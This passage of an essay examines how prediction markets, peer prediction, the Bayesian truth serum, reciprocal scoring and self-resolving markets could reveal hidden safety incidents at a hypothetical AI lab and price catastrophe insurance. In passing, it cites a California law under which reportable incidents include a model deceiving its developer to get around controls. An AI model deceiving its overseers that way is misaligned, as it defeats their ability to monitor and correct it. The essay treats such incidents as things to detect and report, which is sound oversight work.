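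A second contract would help a little if it covered incidents that happen by the end of 2027 but gave the regulator until the end of 2030 to confirm them. If it costs 16 cents when the Lab L contract costs 10, traders may expect a 6% chance that an incident is confirmed too late for the Lab L contract. Three years of lost interest would make the comparison less accurate, and incidents that nobody ever discovers would affect neither price.

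The contract also gives some people a reason to hide an incident. Someone with no existing bet can gain at most $513 by helping L keep one secret, but someone who has already bet on "no" has much more at stake. The colleague who watched L fix its problem honestly lowered the price from 5% to 1%. If L then has another incident, that colleague makes $412 if the regulator never confirms it and loses $16,094 if it does, so keeping the incident secret is worth $16,506 to the colleague.

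On an ordinary exchange, somebody holds a "yes" contract for every "no" contract, and would gain as much from exposing the incident as the "no" holder would from hiding it. But that person is probably an outsider who doesn't know what to look for. It is therefore useful to bar L's staff from trading, even if they would only bet that the company is safe.

### Who could settle a contract on AI risk

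The ideal source for the Lab L contract would be a public register of serious incidents at AI companies, but neither of the best-known laws on AI incidents requires one.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests. From 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary that combines the incidents and leaves out names. The summary could be used to settle a contract on whether any company had an incident, but not one on whether L did.

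The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. It doesn't require the office to publish the reports, and officials must protect companies' confidential information. In both places, the law makes the authorities more likely to hear about an incident at L, but doesn't make traders much more likely to. It also gives the officials who read the reports valuable inside information.

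The US government may eventually do better. In Metaculus' *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents* (2025), 37 forecasters gave a 58.5% chance that a public federal list of AI safety incidents will exist at the start of 2030. A list that first appeared then would be too late for the Lab L contract.

The critic of the strict market on Manifold recommended two public databases of AI incidents, one run by the OECD and one called AIAAIC. Using them could replace one stranger's judgment with a known set of criteria, but they include many kinds of incident. For example, AIAAIC listed the case of a man who used ChatGPT to plan the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel. The market's creator agreed that this was an AI safety incident but doubted that it fitted any of the market's categories. The databases also depend largely on news reports and other public evidence,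 so although they help settle arguments about known incidents, they are nearly useless for finding hidden ones.

Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could be much better judges. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

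If L had similar evaluators, they could read internal reports that the regulator might never see. But L could redact the sentence that settles the contract, or ask for a delay that moves a December finding into January. The incident might also fall outside the agreed scope. L would therefore have to agree in advance to let the evaluators publish an unredacted answer to the contract's question on a fixed date. They should be able to answer "unable to determine", with refunds for everyone, so that L can't turn missing evidence into a "no".

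The evaluators shouldn't trade, and they might not want the job. They depend on L for access, and L could refuse to renew their agreement next year if a verdict embarrassed it. People with money at stake might also treat the evaluators the way Fabian was treated. Even so, the evaluators are the most promising source for questions about what happens inside a company, because they can look for an incident instead of waiting for L to report it.

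### Paying for reports that nobody can check

A sponsor doesn't have to check every answer, because a scoring rule still rewards honesty if there is only some chance that the sponsor will learn the truth (Lehmann 2024, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*). After trading closes, the sponsor could hold a lottery with a 10% chance of triggering a full audit of L, and refund all trades if there is no audit. The employee's expected profit from raising the price to 40% would fall from $5,561 to $556. Setting b at $100,000 would restore it, but the employee would have to deposit about $46,000 and the sponsor would need a reserve of about $300,000. L would also have to give the auditors access.

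If even that is impossible, the sponsor can compare people's reports with one another, using a family of methods called peer prediction. The simplest version pays two people when their answers match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a 2004 game in which pairs of players labelled pictures. It works well only for common knowledge. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. An employee who has read a secret incident report likewise has an incentive to answer that nothing happened.

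Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published a more refined method in 2005, which treats each answer as a forecast of someone else's answer. Lehmann works through an example about journal reviewers that also fits people who test AI models. Suppose 20% of models have a dangerous flaw, and a tester sees a warning sign in 40% of the flawed models and 10% of the others. Before testing, any given tester has a 16% chance of seeing the sign. A tester who sees it should raise the chance of a flaw to 50%, and the chance that a second tester will see the sign to 25%. A tester who doesn't see it should lower the chance that a second tester will see it to about 14%.

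The sponsor therefore treats "I saw it" as a forecast of 25% and "I saw nothing" as a forecast of 14%, and scores the forecast against the second tester's report. Suppose it pays $100 times one minus the squared error. If the second tester is honest, a tester who saw the sign expects $81.25 for admitting it and $80.10 for denying it. The gain from honesty is only $1.15, and it depends on the sponsor having the right starting probabilities and the testers sharing them.

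Testers can earn more by lying together. If they all report nothing, each gets about $98 every time, compared with an average of about $87 if they are all honest. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, people who repeatedly played a simple game of this kind soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more. A comparison group paid a flat fee was more truthful. Lehmann cautions that the game made coordination unusually easy and that telling the truth took no effort, which favored the flat fee.

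### The Bayesian truth serum

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed a method that doesn't need the sponsor to know the starting probabilities. Each person gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. The method rewards people for predicting accurately and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

Suppose the sponsor asks 100 people with some knowledge of L whether it has had a serious incident. Thirty say yes, although everyone predicted that only 10% would. The score for an answer is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. (When predictions differ, the method uses their geometric mean.)

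| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Score for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 10% | ln(30/10) = +1.10 |
| No | 70% | 90% | ln(70/90) = −0.25 |

Everyone also loses 0.15 points for the inaccurate prediction. If a point is worth $100 and each person gets a $50 fee, those who said yes receive about $144 and those who said no receive $9.50. The points add up to zero across the group, so the sponsor pays only the fees.

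This method rewards honesty because people treat their own knowledge as a clue to what others know. Someone who has seen signs of an incident expects more people to have seen them than the rest of the group does, and so expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. The argument holds only if people start from the same beliefs and expect each other to be honest. The original version also needs a large group and a fixed list of answers. Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* praises the method for working even if the people running it never learn the truth, which a prediction market can't normally do.

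The method would still penalize an employee who is the only person to have read L's incident report. If everyone predicts that 5% will say yes and only the employee says yes, the employee scores −1.61 and loses $161, while the other 99 each gain $4 for saying no. The method also can't distinguish knowledge from a shared mistake. If 30 people had believed a false rumour about L, they would have received the same $144.

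There is some evidence that people become more honest when researchers say they are using the truth serum. In a 2012 study by John, Loewenstein and Prelec, slightly more psychologists admitted to questionable research practices when told that the scoring rewarded truthful answers. But in most studies, researchers tell people that the scoring rewards honesty without explaining how, so the studies mainly test whether people believe the claim. In an exception, Weaver and Prelec asked people which names they recognised and included some made-up ones. People who saw only their running scores gradually claimed to recognise fewer of the made-up names.

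Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and concluded that the evidence is still too weak to recommend using them in policy or business. Several are so complicated that participants can't tell what they are being paid for. It may also be false to promise participants that honesty pays best, because whether it does depends on what the others do.

### Scoring people against better-informed people

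Reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed in 2021, is meant to make the comparison more reliable by using groups. The sponsor randomly divides forecasters into groups and pays each group according to how close its median is to another group's. If people expect the other group's median to be close to the truth, their best strategy is to look for the truth themselves. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a version of this method for answers that nobody could check in time.

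In one experiment, 1,284 online participants made forecasts on ten questions. Those who earned more for matching a team of superforecasters were significantly more accurate than those paid a flat fee. They were about as accurate as participants scored against the real outcomes, and they spent as long on the questions and consulted as many sources. Lehmann points out that this setup is easier than the full method, in which two equally skilled groups try to predict each other. Ordinary participants had good reason to think that superforecasters would be closer to the truth.

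The experiment gives some reason to think that this method would get people to make an effort, but less reason to think that it would get them to reveal secrets. One member who has read L's incident report would hardly change the group's median, just as one informed employee hardly changes the average in a survey of L's staff. Even if the whole group learned the secret, its members would earn more by hiding it unless the other group knew it too. Both groups could also rely on the same mistaken article. Large groups make collusion harder, but members who can contact one another could still agree on a number.

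A self-resolving market applies a similar idea to trading. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, let people report probabilities one after another, each seeing all the earlier reports. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few people get a flat fee. Everyone else is paid as if the final report were the truth, so someone who moved the probability from p to q receives

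b × [r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))],

where r is the final report. If the employee raises the probability from 5% to 40% and the market also closes at 40%, the employee receives $5,561, whatever happened at L. If later traders don't believe it and the market closes at 5%, the employee loses $3,326.

The final trader has seen everyone else's reports, so their own report is a reasonable stand-in for the truth. But traders may be tempted to exaggerate, because the formula pays more for agreeing with the final trader on a confident number than on a cautious one. Srinivasan and his co-authors prove that honesty is an equilibrium if enough people with their own evidence report between any trader paid by the formula and the end, because their evidence then outweighs whatever an exaggerator could add. To have an average of 40 traders paid by the formula and ten paid a flat fee, the sponsor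 would give the market a 2% chance of closing after each report.

The proof assumes that traders are rational, are indifferent to risk and start from the same beliefs. It also assumes that each has independent evidence that is informative but not conclusive. These conditions could hold for 50 researchers who have each run a different test on L's public model, but not for an incident that one employee can prove and nobody else has heard of.

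If everyone repeats the opening probability, nobody earns anything, which removes the easiest way to cheat. But a group could agree that its first member will raise the probability from 5% to 90% and the others will keep it there. If they succeed, the first member collects $23,762 from the sponsor without knowing anything about L. Honest traders who tried to correct the probability would lose money.

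Simpler self-resolving markets have done fairly well in small experiments. In one, people guessed the share of black balls in an urn as accurately as people in an ordinary market did, but many had failed a test on the rules. In another, with 78 participants, the self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and on yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance. Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to run experiments on their own design.

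### Pricing insurance against an AI catastrophe

The most ambitious proposal is to use these methods for disasters too large for private insurers. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) wants the US government to cover such disasters and charge AI developers a fee for every large training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a yearly survey scored with the Bayesian truth serum.

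If the survey estimated a 0.1% chance that a training run would cause a $1 trillion disaster, a fee equal to the expected damage would be $1 billion. A developer could lower the estimate and pay less by making its model safer. Trout contrasts this with nuclear power, where the government's fee depended on a plant's maximum output, so operators couldn't reduce it by running the plant more carefully.

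*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a later proposal, also takes nuclear power as its model but gives private companies more of the risk. Under the US scheme for nuclear accidents, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million and the industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, with the government as a backstop. The paper recommends a similar arrangement for AI, partly because it gives private insurers the confidence to offer cover. The truth serum would be most useful for pricing the government's layer, which has few past losses to base a price on.

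Developers would have a strong reason to understate the risk. If their answers lowered the estimate from 0.1% to 0.08%, each would save $200 million per training run, far more than a survey normally pays. Trout suggests either making the truth-serum payments very large or ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Most respondents would be independent experts. The government would fine collusion and reward people who report it. It would also bar respondents from surveying the experts just before the official survey, since they could use the results to game the scoring.

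If a developer's own answers are ignored when setting its fee, it has no direct reason to understate the risk, but it may still have a reason to overstate it, because that would raise its competitors' fees. The independent experts' answers would help correct for this, but most of the experts would lack the private information that is the main reason for surveying developers. If all the developers knew about the same unpublished danger, they could gain more by all hiding it than by answering honestly, and their answers would look normal next to those of experts who didn't know about it.

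One advantage of the plan over government inspections is that developers could report how dangerous they think a model is without revealing the security flaw that worries them. Trout accepts that the truth serum needs more testing but finds the existing studies consistent with the theory. Lehmann's more cautious reading seems right for a fee of this size. The government could first run the survey without charging anyone, include questions about incidents that embedded evaluators will check within a year, and see whether the developers' answers are more accurate than the independent experts'.
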